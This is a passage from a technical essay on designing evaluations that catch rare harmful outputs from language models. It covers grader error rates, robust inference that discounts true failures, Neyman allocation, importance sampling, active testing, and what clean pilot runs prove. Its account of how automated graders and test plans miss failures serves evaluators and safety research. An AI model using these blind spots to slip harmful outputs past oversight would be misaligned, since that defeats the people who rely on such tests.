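where n_i is the number of runs on input i, θ_i its failure probability and s_i the chance that the grader flags a failure there. In the six-site study the counterpart of θ_i is the same everywhere, so the design can only change s_i. Raising s_i from 67.7% to 81.8% multiplies the failures found by 1.2. Moving a run from an input that fails 0.1% of the time to one that fails 10% of the time multiplies them by 100. The sensor simulations cannot show any effect of this kind.

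Buchhorn and colleagues also flag readings for a different purpose than an evaluator would. They distinguish faulty sensors from extreme river events such as pollution, and say that confusing the two wastes effort, but they simulate only faults. A harmful answer from a model is more like pollution, because it really happened and the test is meant to find it. If an evaluator copied the procedure and removed any score that differed sharply from the scores of similar prompts, the detector's sensitivity to true failures would be the share of them it deleted.

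The corruption also behaves differently here, because grading errors depend on the input. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 answers, each judged in four harm categories. Of the resulting 5,000 decisions, about 2.9% were harmful according to the human labels. The grader caught 48% of the harmful cases, and only 23% of its flags were right. Answers with an educational or explanatory framing accounted for 47% of its errors. Violence produced the most false alarms and sexual content the most missed cases. With such a grader, the choice of prompts affects how many corrupted outputs the evaluator collects, and a plan that favours prompts likely to be flagged may drift towards those whose answers the grader misjudges.

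### How robust inference can discount a true failure

Other methods keep the suspicious result and reduce its influence. Statisticians call inference robust when a few bad observations can't change the conclusion much.

One approach, called Gibbs or generalised Bayesian inference, replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with exp(−wℓ). The loss ℓ measures how badly a parameter value fits the data, and w controls how far the data can move the posterior. When w is close to zero, the posterior stays near the prior whatever the data are.

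Overstall and colleagues use this to plan experiments when the statistical model may be wrong. They simulate results from a separate "designer distribution", which should be flexible enough to come closer to reality than the model used for the analysis. An evaluator could include small regions of failure in that distribution even when the surrogate can't represent them. The planner would then at least simulate their effect on the error, although the utility would still not reward finding them.

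Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, deal with outliers directly and note that Overstall and colleagues do not. Their method gives data that look contaminated less weight, both in the analysis and in the choice of the next experiment. For a result y where the method expects γ, the weight is

$$r(y)=\omega\left(1+\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

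The largest possible weight is ω, and c sets how quickly the weight falls as y moves away from γ. An earlier proposal sets c² equal to the surrogate's predictive variance. Barlas and colleagues found that this variance can shrink before the surrogate predicts accurately, so good data look like outliers. They lower c on a fixed schedule instead.

An evaluator could have the same problem. In the earlier example of a narrow band of failures between two harmless prompts, the true severity was about twenty standard deviations from the prediction. If the evaluator tested a prompt in that band, and c were one standard deviation, the result would receive about 5% of the full weight.

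Robust design can still help with search. In one experiment, Barlas and colleagues tried to locate two signal-emitting objects from 30 measurements, some of them corrupted. In their illustration, the robust method found both objects and the standard method did not. But each object affects readings over a wide area in a known way, so several readings can support one another. A lone jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) would not give such support, though a broad region of failures might. Robustness also slows learning. On a drug-dosing problem with clean data, the robust method fell behind the standard one.

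*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls the earlier Gibbs-based approaches ad hoc. It proposes choosing the design that provides the most information under unfavourable departures from the assumed model. The criterion still measures information about the unknown parameters and gives no extra weight to finding a failure.

The effect on a Gaussian process can be worked out by hand. Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2025), in *Robust and Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, use a weight of the same form, centred on the prior prediction m(x). If a score equal to the prediction keeps its normal weight, any other score behaves as if its noise variance were

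$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{(y-m(x))^2}{c^2}\right).$$

The earlier examples used a prior with a predicted severity of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.01. If c is also 0.2 and a prompt produces the worst possible answer, with a severity of 1.0, the standard surrogate raises its prediction for that prompt to 0.84. The robust surrogate treats the noise variance as 0.17 instead of 0.01, and raises its prediction only to 0.36. After ten such failures in a row, the robust prediction is 0.78, still below the standard surrogate's prediction after one.

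Although the robust surrogate discounts the failure, its standard deviation at that prompt stays near 0.18, against 0.09 for the standard surrogate. A plan that minimises variance is therefore more likely to run the prompt again, which partly offsets the discounting.

The setting of c can make rare failures especially easy to miss. Sinaga and colleagues set c at the 80th percentile of the distances between scores and predictions, and got the best results at the 85th when they tested other settings. This was reasonable for their data, which had 10% artificial outliers. But if 1% of the answers in an evaluation are harmful and the rest score close to the prediction, the distances for the harmful answers will all exceed a c set this way.

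Another family of methods assumes noise with heavy tails, usually a Student-t distribution, under which large errors are unusual but possible. Under normal noise, an error of eight standard deviations has a density about 10^14 times lower than an error of zero, so the surrogate's predictions have to move towards the result. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the ratio is only about 1,200, and the surrogate can treat a failure surrounded by harmless results as a bad reading.

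These methods don't reliably improve the search either. *Practical Bayesian Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt, 2018) found that robust regression alone often gave poor results when searching for a function's best value, and added a step that classifies points as outliers. In Sinaga and colleagues' four regression tests with artificial outliers, the Student-t version had a larger average error than every other method, including the ordinary surrogate.

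Which data count as outliers depends on the question. Sinaga and colleagues demonstrate their method on data from a day in April 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of an explosion at the White House. Share prices dropped and recovered within minutes. Treating those minutes as outliers makes sense when estimating the underlying state of the market. But the trades at those prices were real, and they are the day's most important data for a regulator who wants to know whether a false message can crash the market.

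### What specificity is worth when failures are rare

Buchhorn and colleagues had a good reason to care about false alarms, and the reason becomes stronger as failures become rarer. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of runs. A grader flags 90% of the failures and also 1% of the harmless outputs. The chance that a flagged output is a failure is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.001\times0.9}{0.001\times0.9+0.999\times0.01}\approx 8\%.$$

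A perfect sensitivity of 100% would raise this only to 9%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Grading the flagged outputs a second time can make the flags more reliable with little extra grading. In 100,000 runs, the first grading flags 1,089 outputs, so regrading only those adds about 1% to the number of gradings. If the second grader has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, 89% of the flags on which both graders agree are correct.

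| Rule | True failures flagged, out of 100 | Harmless outputs flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two gradings agree, errors independent | 81 | 10 | **89%** |
| Two gradings agree, errors correlated at 0.39 | 85 | 397 | 18% |

The last row uses a correlation measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), where nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

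Those judges made far more errors than the grader in this example, so a correlation of 0.39 may be too high for rare false alarms. But even at 0.05, only 58% of the flags both graders agree on would be right. If both mistake a first-aid lesson for a description of violence, the evaluator learns very little from their agreement. A human with a different kind of evidence, or a check that runs the model's code, is more likely to give an independent second grade.

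False alarms also bias the estimated failure rate. In the example, the grader flags 1.089% of outputs when the true failure rate is 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct this bias using the grader's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f (one minus the specificity). If the grader flags a share p of outputs, the corrected failure rate is (p − f)/(s − f). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both error rates from a small set of outputs with trusted labels, then adjusts the pass threshold to account for them. In the example, to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would test whether the flagged share is below 1.089%.

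When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the evaluator believes that the false-alarm rate is 1.05% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate drops from 0.1% to 0.044%. Checking 1,000 harmless outputs by hand gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for the false-alarm rate, which is three times the failure rate. Grading the flagged outputs again avoids much of this error because it removes most of the false alarms instead of subtracting an estimate of their number.

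### A flood of false alarms in practice

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products millions of teachers use. Over six months, its graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model did not agree with 94% of those flags, though it also makes mistakes, so some of them may have been correct. In a separate incident, a vendor's upgrade of one grading model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the products had not become worse.

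For most failure types, the team now has the same grading model judge an output up to five times and report a failure only if every run finds one. The team also chose the grading model separately for each type and rewrote the rubrics to reserve failure for clear, serious cases. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 48.9% (43 of 88). The new graders also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had constructed as a check.

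The published results don't separate the effects of the three changes, and the team tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases. The severe examples were deliberately unambiguous, so they don't show how many moderate failures the new system misses. Requiring all five runs to agree can make it miss more of these. If a grader flags a borderline failure half the time and each run is independent, all five runs flag it only 3% of the time. Repeating one model with one rubric also removes only random errors, so a consistent misreading appears in every run.

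The team keeps outputs with split verdicts in a lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this suitable for reviewing products after the fact but inappropriate for user-facing moderation, where a missed failure does immediate harm.

Re-grading flagged outputs doesn't find failures that the first grader missed. In the 100,000-run example, ten failures are among 98,911 passes, so an evaluator who re-graded a random sample of passes would have to grade nearly 10,000, on average, to find each one. A weaker first grader misses a larger share of failures. If the grader that Hu and colleagues tested were paired with an independent second grader with the same error rates, about 75% of the answers flagged by both would be harmful, but both would flag only 23% of the harmful answers.

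### Grading again instead of deleting

An evaluator can regrade a saved model output at any time, whereas a river sensor's reading is hard to check later because the water has moved on. Regrading can distinguish a harmless answer with a wrong grade from a true failure unlike anything around it, even though an outlier detector would flag both in the same way.

Suppose a group of prompts has an expected failure rate of 1%, with a prior worth 100 earlier runs. The evaluator runs one more prompt, and the grader from the example above flags the output. The estimated failure rate, adjusted for the grader's error rates, rises to about 1.5%. If an independent second grading confirms the failure, the estimate rises to 2.0%, and if the second grading finds no failure, it falls back to 1.1%. Deleting the result as an outlier leaves the estimate at 1.0% whether or not the failure was real.

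The same check can correct a robust surrogate. Sinaga and colleagues let an expert correct suspected outliers and use the corrections to set the prior prediction, partly because discarding results wastes the budget already spent on them. If an evaluator did the same with a confirmed failure, the surrogate's prediction at that prompt would move towards the failure, and the result would regain most of its lost weight.

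Grading the same output again tests whether the record is right, while running the prompt again measures how often the model fails. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that ten more runs will all be harmless. Those ten passes are good evidence that the failure is uncommon, but almost no evidence that the recorded one didn't happen.

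## Does minimising the error of the failure rate send tests towards failures?

Bayesian quadrature, the Gaussian-process method for estimating an average, chooses the same inputs whether or not the model fails on them. Pass-or-fail scores change this, because a run reduces the error more in a group where the model sometimes fails than in one where it almost never does. A plan that minimises the error of the overall failure rate therefore favours groups with failures. But it also favours large groups, so a small dangerous group may get almost no runs.

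### Neyman allocation

Suppose the evaluator divides the pool into groups. Group g has a share W_g of expected use and a failure probability θ_g, and it gets n_g of the n runs. The estimated failure rate is the sum of W_g times the share of runs that failed in each group. Its variance is

$$\sum_g \frac{W_g^2\sigma_g^2}{n_g},\qquad \sigma_g=\sqrt{\theta_g(1-\theta_g)},$$

where σ_g is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result in the group. One more run on group g lowers the variance by about (W_g σ_g / n_g)². If that amount were larger in one group than in another, the evaluator could reduce the error by moving a run there. At the best split it is equal everywhere, which gives

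$$n_g=n\,\frac{W_g\sigma_g}{\sum_h W_h\sigma_h}.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Neyman (1934), who derived it for social surveys. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, point out that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had the idea earlier and that Neyman did not acknowledge it.

For rare failures, σ_g is close to √θ_g, so a group that fails 100 times as often as another of the same size gets about ten times as many runs. The number of runs is directly proportional to group size, so a group 100 times smaller gets one hundredth as many runs at the same failure probability. Since σ can't exceed 0.5, the smaller group gets fewer runs than the larger one, whatever its own failure rate, if the larger one fails on between 0.0025% and 50% of runs.

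Neyman faced a similar trade-off in a survey of Polish workers. It would have been unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts where 5% of people were workers as of districts where 60% were. But Neyman didn't think it was always wise to leave out the 5% districts, because they could contain just as many workers in total.

### Three groups and 1,000 runs

In practice the standard deviations are unknown, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes, and the evaluator has to learn them during the test. An invented example with known probabilities shows what the rule does without this learning.

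Group A is 90% of use and fails on 0.01% of runs. Group B is 9.99% of use and fails on 1%. Group C is 0.01% of use but fails on 5%. The true failure rate is 0.109%, and the evaluator has 1,000 runs.

| Plan | Runs on A, B and C | Standard error of the failure rate, in percentage points | Expected number of failures seen | Chance of seeing a failure in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from use | 900, 100, 0.1 (on average) | 0.105 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
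| Smallest error in the failure rate (Neyman) | 475, 524, 1 | **0.060** | 5.3 | 5% |
| Smallest error in each group's own rate, weighted by use | 220, 729, 51 | 0.071 | 9.9 | 93% |
| Smallest error in a severity-weighted average | 221, 244, 535 | 0.088 | 29 | almost 100% |

Neyman allocation estimates the failure rate well. Random sampling would need about 3,000 runs to match its standard error. Neyman allocation also finds about five times as many failures as random sampling does, nearly all of them in group B.

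Group C accounts for only 0.0005 of the 0.109 percentage points. The evaluator would slightly reduce the expected squared error by skipping C and assuming that it never fails. One run can only estimate C's failure probability as 0% or 100%, and on average that estimate is further from the true 5% than a guess of zero. In 95% of evaluations, the single run passes and C adds nothing to the overall estimate. In the other 5%, C adds 20 times its true contribution. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many evaluations is correct, but most evaluators carry out the evaluation only once.

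The plan in the third row uses the allocation that Ji, Logan and colleagues derived for estimating every group's accuracy. This allocation puts the group's size under the square root as well, so C's small size reduces its share of the tests far less.

For the last row, suppose a failure in C is 1,000 times as bad as one in A or B. The evaluator now estimates the average of s_g θ_g over expected use, where s_g is the severity of a failure in group g. The standard deviation in each group is multiplied by s_g too, and the allocation becomes

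$$n_g\propto W_g\,s_g\,\sigma_g.$$

C gets 535 runs, and the evaluator is almost certain to see it fail. The estimate of the ordinary failure rate loses surprisingly little accuracy, and it is still more accurate than the estimate from random sampling.

The last three plans all minimise an expected squared error with the same groups, probabilities and budget, but the chance of seeing C fail ranges from 5% to almost 100%. So the quantity being averaged, and the weights in that average, can matter as much as the decision to minimise error.

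### Importance sampling

If the evaluator can predict a failure probability for each input, there is no need to form groups. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q(x) in place of their distribution in expected use, p(x), and corrects for the difference afterwards:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i,$$

where y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the evaluator draws an input ten times as often as it occurs in use, each of its failures counts for a tenth. The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every input that can fail.

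Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√θ(x), where θ(x) is the input's failure probability. This is Neyman's rule applied to individual inputs when failures are rare. They tested this way of sampling on a simulated car and a simulated walking figure, using the failures of weaker versions saved during training to predict where each would fail. Estimating the car's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 11,000 runs with random testing and 750 with their method. For the walking figure, it took 510,000 and 15,000.

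The same predictor reduced the number of runs far more when the aim was to find a single failure. In the median case, finding one took 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the walking figure. A search for one failure can keep testing whichever input looks worst, while an estimate of the failure rate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to it.

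It may seem better to drop the square root and sample in proportion to the expected number of failures, p(x)θ(x). For n draws the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2\,\theta(x)}{q(x)}-\mu^2\right),$$

where μ is the true failure rate. Random sampling has q = p, and the sum is then μ. With q = pθ/μ the sum is μ times the share of use on which the model can fail at all. If every input fails at least occasionally, that share is 1, and sampling in proportion to failures is exactly as inaccurate as sampling at random. The evaluator sees many more failures, but the inputs that seldom fail get so few runs that each of their failures has a huge weight. The square root avoids this. The two rules agree if all the inputs that can fail have the same failure probability. If that probability is 100%, so that every input either always fails or never does, the variance is zero.

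This helps to explain the results of Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers, and counted a failure when the majority vote of several answers was wrong. Failures were very concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the failures of the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method, the cross-entropy method, repeats three steps:

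1. Sample versions of the problem and record which ones fail.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that are common among the failures.
3. Sample again from the new distribution.

After ten rounds they mix in a share of the original distribution, between 10% and 50%, and compute the importance-weighted estimate. The mixing limits how much one failure can count, so that with a 10% share, for example, no weight can exceed 10.

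In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with 16 votes per question, this took 156 times fewer samples than random sampling for the same precision. With four votes on the same problem, it took only 1.06 times fewer. Most of the savings in the study were between one and ten times, and there was hardly any saving where failures were spread widely. Kim and colleagues say that voting increases the saving because it cancels out random mistakes and so concentrates the failures. The variance formula suggests that voting also helps by bringing results closer to all-or-nothing, which is when their target distribution, proportional to the failure probability, works best.

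The savings may not carry over to a test for harmful answers. A user usually receives one answer. If a prompt produces a dangerous reply on 10% of runs, a majority vote over 16 answers will almost never count that prompt as a failure.

### Active testing

Researchers have long used importance sampling to evaluate classifiers. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) adapts the sampling as labels arrive, for problems such as record linkage, where there may be one true match among a million candidates. In the version now called active testing, a surrogate model predicts which inputs the evaluated model gets wrong. The budget usually goes to labels or grades, since producing the outputs often costs little compared with having an expert check them.

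Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose each input at random, with a probability proportional to its predicted loss. The loss is a number for how wrong an answer is, and could be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. They don't label any input twice, so the weights need a small change. If the pool has N inputs, the budget is M labels, and the evaluator chose the m-th input with probability q, its weight is

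$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q}-1\right).$$

Uniform random selection gives every input a weight of 1. When an evaluator selects 50 inputs from a pool of 1,000 non-uniformly, the first input picked has a weight of 0.14 if its selection probability was ten times the uniform probability, and 9.6 if it was a tenth. Without these weights, the estimated error rate would be too high because the evaluator deliberately picked difficult inputs.

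On two standard image-recognition benchmarks, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy, and on a harder one about half as many. The results depended heavily on the surrogate. When a neural network served as its own surrogate on a small clothing-image task, active testing did worse than random sampling. On the hardest benchmark, the network's confidence underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude, and a group of separately trained networks avoided most of those mistakes. Even a random forest, a much simpler model, made a good surrogate because its errors differed from the network's.

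Kossen and colleagues also tried selecting inputs by information gain, which is popular for choosing training data. It did worse than selecting by predicted uncertainty. Information gain favours inputs whose uncertainty more data would remove, but the average in an evaluation also includes failures that would stay unpredictable with more data.

#### Leaving out the weights

A year later, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) removed the weights in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. The surrogate predicts the loss of every input in the pool, labelled or not, and the estimate is the plain average of these predictions. As in Bayesian quadrature, the labels are used to improve the surrogate. The method selects inputs where the surrogate is uncertain and that uncertainty affects the loss.

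In one experiment, the evaluated model was trained on handwritten digits with no sevens. The test inputs came from a pool of 60,000 digits of all kinds. Selecting by predicted loss picked sevens almost exclusively, and the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits. The new rule picked mostly sevens at first, then shifted to other digits once it had enough sevens, and gave the most accurate estimate. Both rules directed tests towards the failures, but sevens are about a tenth of all digits, so they are much more like group B than group C.

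Another experiment trained a surrogate on 40,000 images and never updated it. The estimate used none of the 50 test labels but was still more accurate than active testing with weights, which did use them. This worked because the test images resembled the training images. In the experiment with the missing sevens, a surrogate without updates did poorly. As with ProEval, the surrogate may predict zero for a kind of failure that is absent from its training data, and there are no weights to correct this.

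### Language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to use the method on large models. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt and no retraining. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text-classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for a model with 70 billion. The version without weights did worse in nearly every case, because its estimate depends directly on the surrogate, which was now rather crude.

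The weighted version also failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target on the film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss had the wrong label, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A few wrong labels could distort the estimate this much because the surrogate predicted with high confidence that the model would get these reviews right, so each had a low probability of selection and a large weight when selected. A real failure that the surrogate didn't predict would have the same effect, which is another reason to grade a result again before deleting it.

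Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, study models that write out their answers, where the weighted method no longer beat random sampling in their tests. They return to groups:

1. A smaller surrogate model answers every question ten times.
2. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups according to how much the answers differ in meaning.
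3. The average agreement in a group, p, serves as a guess at how often the target model is right, and √(p(1 − p)) stands in for the unknown standard deviation.
4. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75).
5. The evaluator labels a random sample from each group and averages the results by group size.

The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, because selection within each group is random. On four benchmarks of knowledge, science and image questions, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling, and 22.9% fewer on average. With 70 labels, it reduced the squared error by up to 28%.

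These savings are modest, and a better surrogate wouldn't raise them much. On one benchmark, the method's squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's. The exact Neyman allocation, which uses standard deviations that no evaluator would have, gave 82.8%, and dividing the labels by group size alone gave 91.4%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) allocates human labels using the predictions of automatic judges. On one set of human preferences, its squared error was 3% lower than with allocation by size for one judge and 7% lower for another. When failures are common, the standard deviations differ little between groups, so there is little to gain. In the three-group example, the standard deviations differ by a factor of more than 20, and the squared error falls by two-thirds.

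The 0.75 added in step 4 would remove most of that gain. It stops a group from losing nearly all its labels when the surrogate is confident, and it worked better than larger values in the tests. But √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5, so the whole factor lies between 0.75 and 1.25. No group can be sampled more than 1.7 times as densely as another, apart from a minimum of one label per group. Even if the three failure probabilities were known exactly, the rule would give A, B and C about 889, 110 and 1 runs. The standard error would be 0.099 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.105 from random sampling. Liu and colleagues chose 0.75 using a benchmark of academic questions, and an evaluator of rare failures would need a much smaller value.

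None of these methods is designed to find new failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explicitly treats finding them as a separate aim, and uses its extra runs on prompts where a short first test may have missed a failure.

### Who sets the severity weights?

Test data cannot show that one failure is 1,000 times as bad as another. Whoever is responsible for the decision that the test supports, such as the developer or a regulator, should make that judgement. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company which decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By that weighting, a car that causes accidents more often than once in 100 million miles does more harm than good.

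Published severity scores are rarely this definite:

- *MME-Safety* (2026) has GPT-4o rate the harm behind each request from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 is minor and 7 to 10 is lethal or catastrophic, and reports averages of these ratings.
- *SciHazard* (2026) multiplies a hazard level from 1 to 5 by a factor between ¼ and 1 for how usable and how new the harmful information is. The worst possible answer therefore counts 20 times as much as the mildest one that isn't a refusal.
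- In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a model grades answers on four levels that combine severity with the likelihood of real-world harm.
- *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores likelihood and severity separately, each from 1 to 7. The likelihood depends on the user, because advice to take on a large debt is more dangerous for somebody with no income.

These scales can rank answers or compare models. If an evaluator uses them as weights in an average, though, a 10 counts as exactly ten times as bad as a 1, and few people would accept ten minor harms as equal to one catastrophe. An evaluator who combines such a score with shares of use should also check what "likelihood" means in it. The weight should include the chance that a harmful answer leads to real harm, but not the chance that somebody asks the question, because the share of use already includes that.

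In the three-group example, the weight on C changes the plan as follows.

| Weight of a failure in C | Runs on A, B and C | Chance of seeing a failure in B | Chance of seeing a failure in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475, 524, 1 | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | 470, 519, 11 | 99% | 43% |
| 100 | 426, 471, 103 | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 221, 244, 535 | 91% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 38, 42, 920 | 34% | almost 100% |

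If the right weight is 1,000, planning with 100 or 10,000 makes the standard error of the severity-weighted average about 74% larger, and planning with 1 makes it 17 times as large. So the weight only has to be roughly the right size. A weight that is far too high also takes runs away from other groups. At 10,000, the evaluator will probably see no failure in B, even though B accounts for 91% of failures in use.

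An evaluator who keeps each group's results separate can change the weights after the test and recompute the average, but can't change how the runs were allocated. If C had a single run and it passed, its estimated failure probability is zero, so C adds nothing to the average whether its severity is 1,000 or a million.

The weights also depend on knowing which prompts belong to C. Suppose the evaluator hasn't noticed that C differs from B and has grouped them together, but still gives each of C's failures a severity of 1,000 when one turns up. The rare severe failures make the combined group's standard deviation very large, so Neyman allocation gives it 987 of the 1,000 runs. Only one prompt in 1,000 in that group comes from C, so on average about one run tests a prompt from C. The chance of seeing C fail is 5%, the same as without severity weights.

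## What happens when the first tests show no failures?

The allocations for groups A, B and C assumed that the evaluator already knew each group's failure rate. In practice the evaluator has to estimate these rates from a pilot, a small first round of runs. If the pilot has ten runs on each group, group C, which fails on 5% of runs, passes all ten about 60% of the time. Group B fails on 1% and passes all ten about 90% of the time. Group A fails on 0.01% and almost always passes all ten.

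The simplest way to use the pilot is to put each group's observed failure rate into the formula for Neyman allocation. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule. A group with no observed failures has an observed standard deviation of zero, so the rule assigns it no more tests.

| Groups that fail in the pilot | How often this happens | Where the plug-in rule sends the other 970 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | Nowhere, because every group has a weight of zero |
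| C only | 36% | All to C |
| B only | 6% | All to B |
| B and C | 4% | All but one or two to B |

If only B fails in the pilot, the evaluator never tests C again and reports that it doesn't fail. If only C fails, the evaluator learns C's failure probability very precisely but assumes that A and B never fail. The estimated failure rate is then about 0.0005%, when the true rate is 0.109%. The estimate also looks precise, with a calculated standard error of about 0.00007 percentage points, because groups with no observed variance add nothing to the standard error.

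A longer pilot helps only with the more common failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 59 runs in C, 299 in B and nearly 30,000 in A.

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, study the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. They show that after a small pilot, the plug-in rule can give a less precise estimate than an equal split when the two groups have similar variances or when the outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that most of the variance comes from a few extreme values. Rare failures produce very high kurtosis. A pass-or-fail score with a 1% failure probability has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

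*When and How to Pilot* (2026) traces the loss to dividing by an estimated standard deviation that is far too small. An outcome between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, but if the pilot badly underestimates a group's variance, that group gets so few runs that its contribution to the final error can be arbitrarily large.

The same effect occurs with language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, collected 1,024 answers to every question from six models on 18 sets of benchmark questions, then simulated different ways of dividing a smaller budget of runs. Their version of the plug-in rule gives every question at least one run after the pilot, and a question whose pilot runs all gave the same result usually gets only that one. Even when the pilot length was chosen in hindsight, the rule reduced the variance of the average score by only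 6% to 9% compared with running every question equally often. An allocation based on the true probabilities would have reduced it by about 60%.

### How much ten clean runs rule out

If a group's failure probability is θ, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, u, is the failure probability at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

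The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand clean runs give a limit of 0.3%, and a hundred give 3%. The approximation is rough for ten runs, where the exact limit is 26%. So a group that fails a quarter of the time could still produce the pilot record that the plug-in rule treats as settled. The evaluator would need 299 clean runs in C to bring its limit below 1%.

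The limit applies only to the mix of inputs the evaluator sampled. If 1,000 random runs from expected use all pass, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But there is a 90% chance that none of those runs tested C. C could fail every time and still add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

Repeated runs on one prompt also give less evidence than runs on different prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. A test of 200 random prompts with five runs each has a 13% chance of showing no failures, compared with 0.004% for a test of 1,000 random prompts with one run each.

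A grader that misses failures weakens the limit further. Hu and colleagues tested a grader that caught 48% of the harmful cases. With that grader, the upper limit after n unflagged outputs would be about 6/n.

Published reports of zero failures often omit the information needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results that AI developers have reported. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, each with 30 attempts, and a Google result counted challenges, each with between 5 and 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. If a report gives neither a count nor a rounding rule, 0% may not mean that nothing failed, since four failures in 1,000 runs also round to 0%.

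Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean record should change somebody's mind. The ratio compares how probable the record is for a safer model and for a more dangerous one. Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. If the dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts and the safer one on 0.5%, a clean record is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. At those lower rates, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record.

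The choice of inputs can greatly change how much a test without failures shows. Suppose an attack succeeds against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful attack then raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to learn as much from an ordinary benchmark on which the dangerous model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. But an attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however often it succeeds.

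### What the prior decides

A Bayesian evaluator combines the pilot results with a prior, so no group has an estimated failure probability of zero. If a Beta prior has mean m and counts as w earlier runs, the mean after n runs without a failure is mw/(w + n). The uniform prior has a mean of 0.5 and counts as two runs, so the mean after ten runs without a failure is 1/12, or 8.3%.

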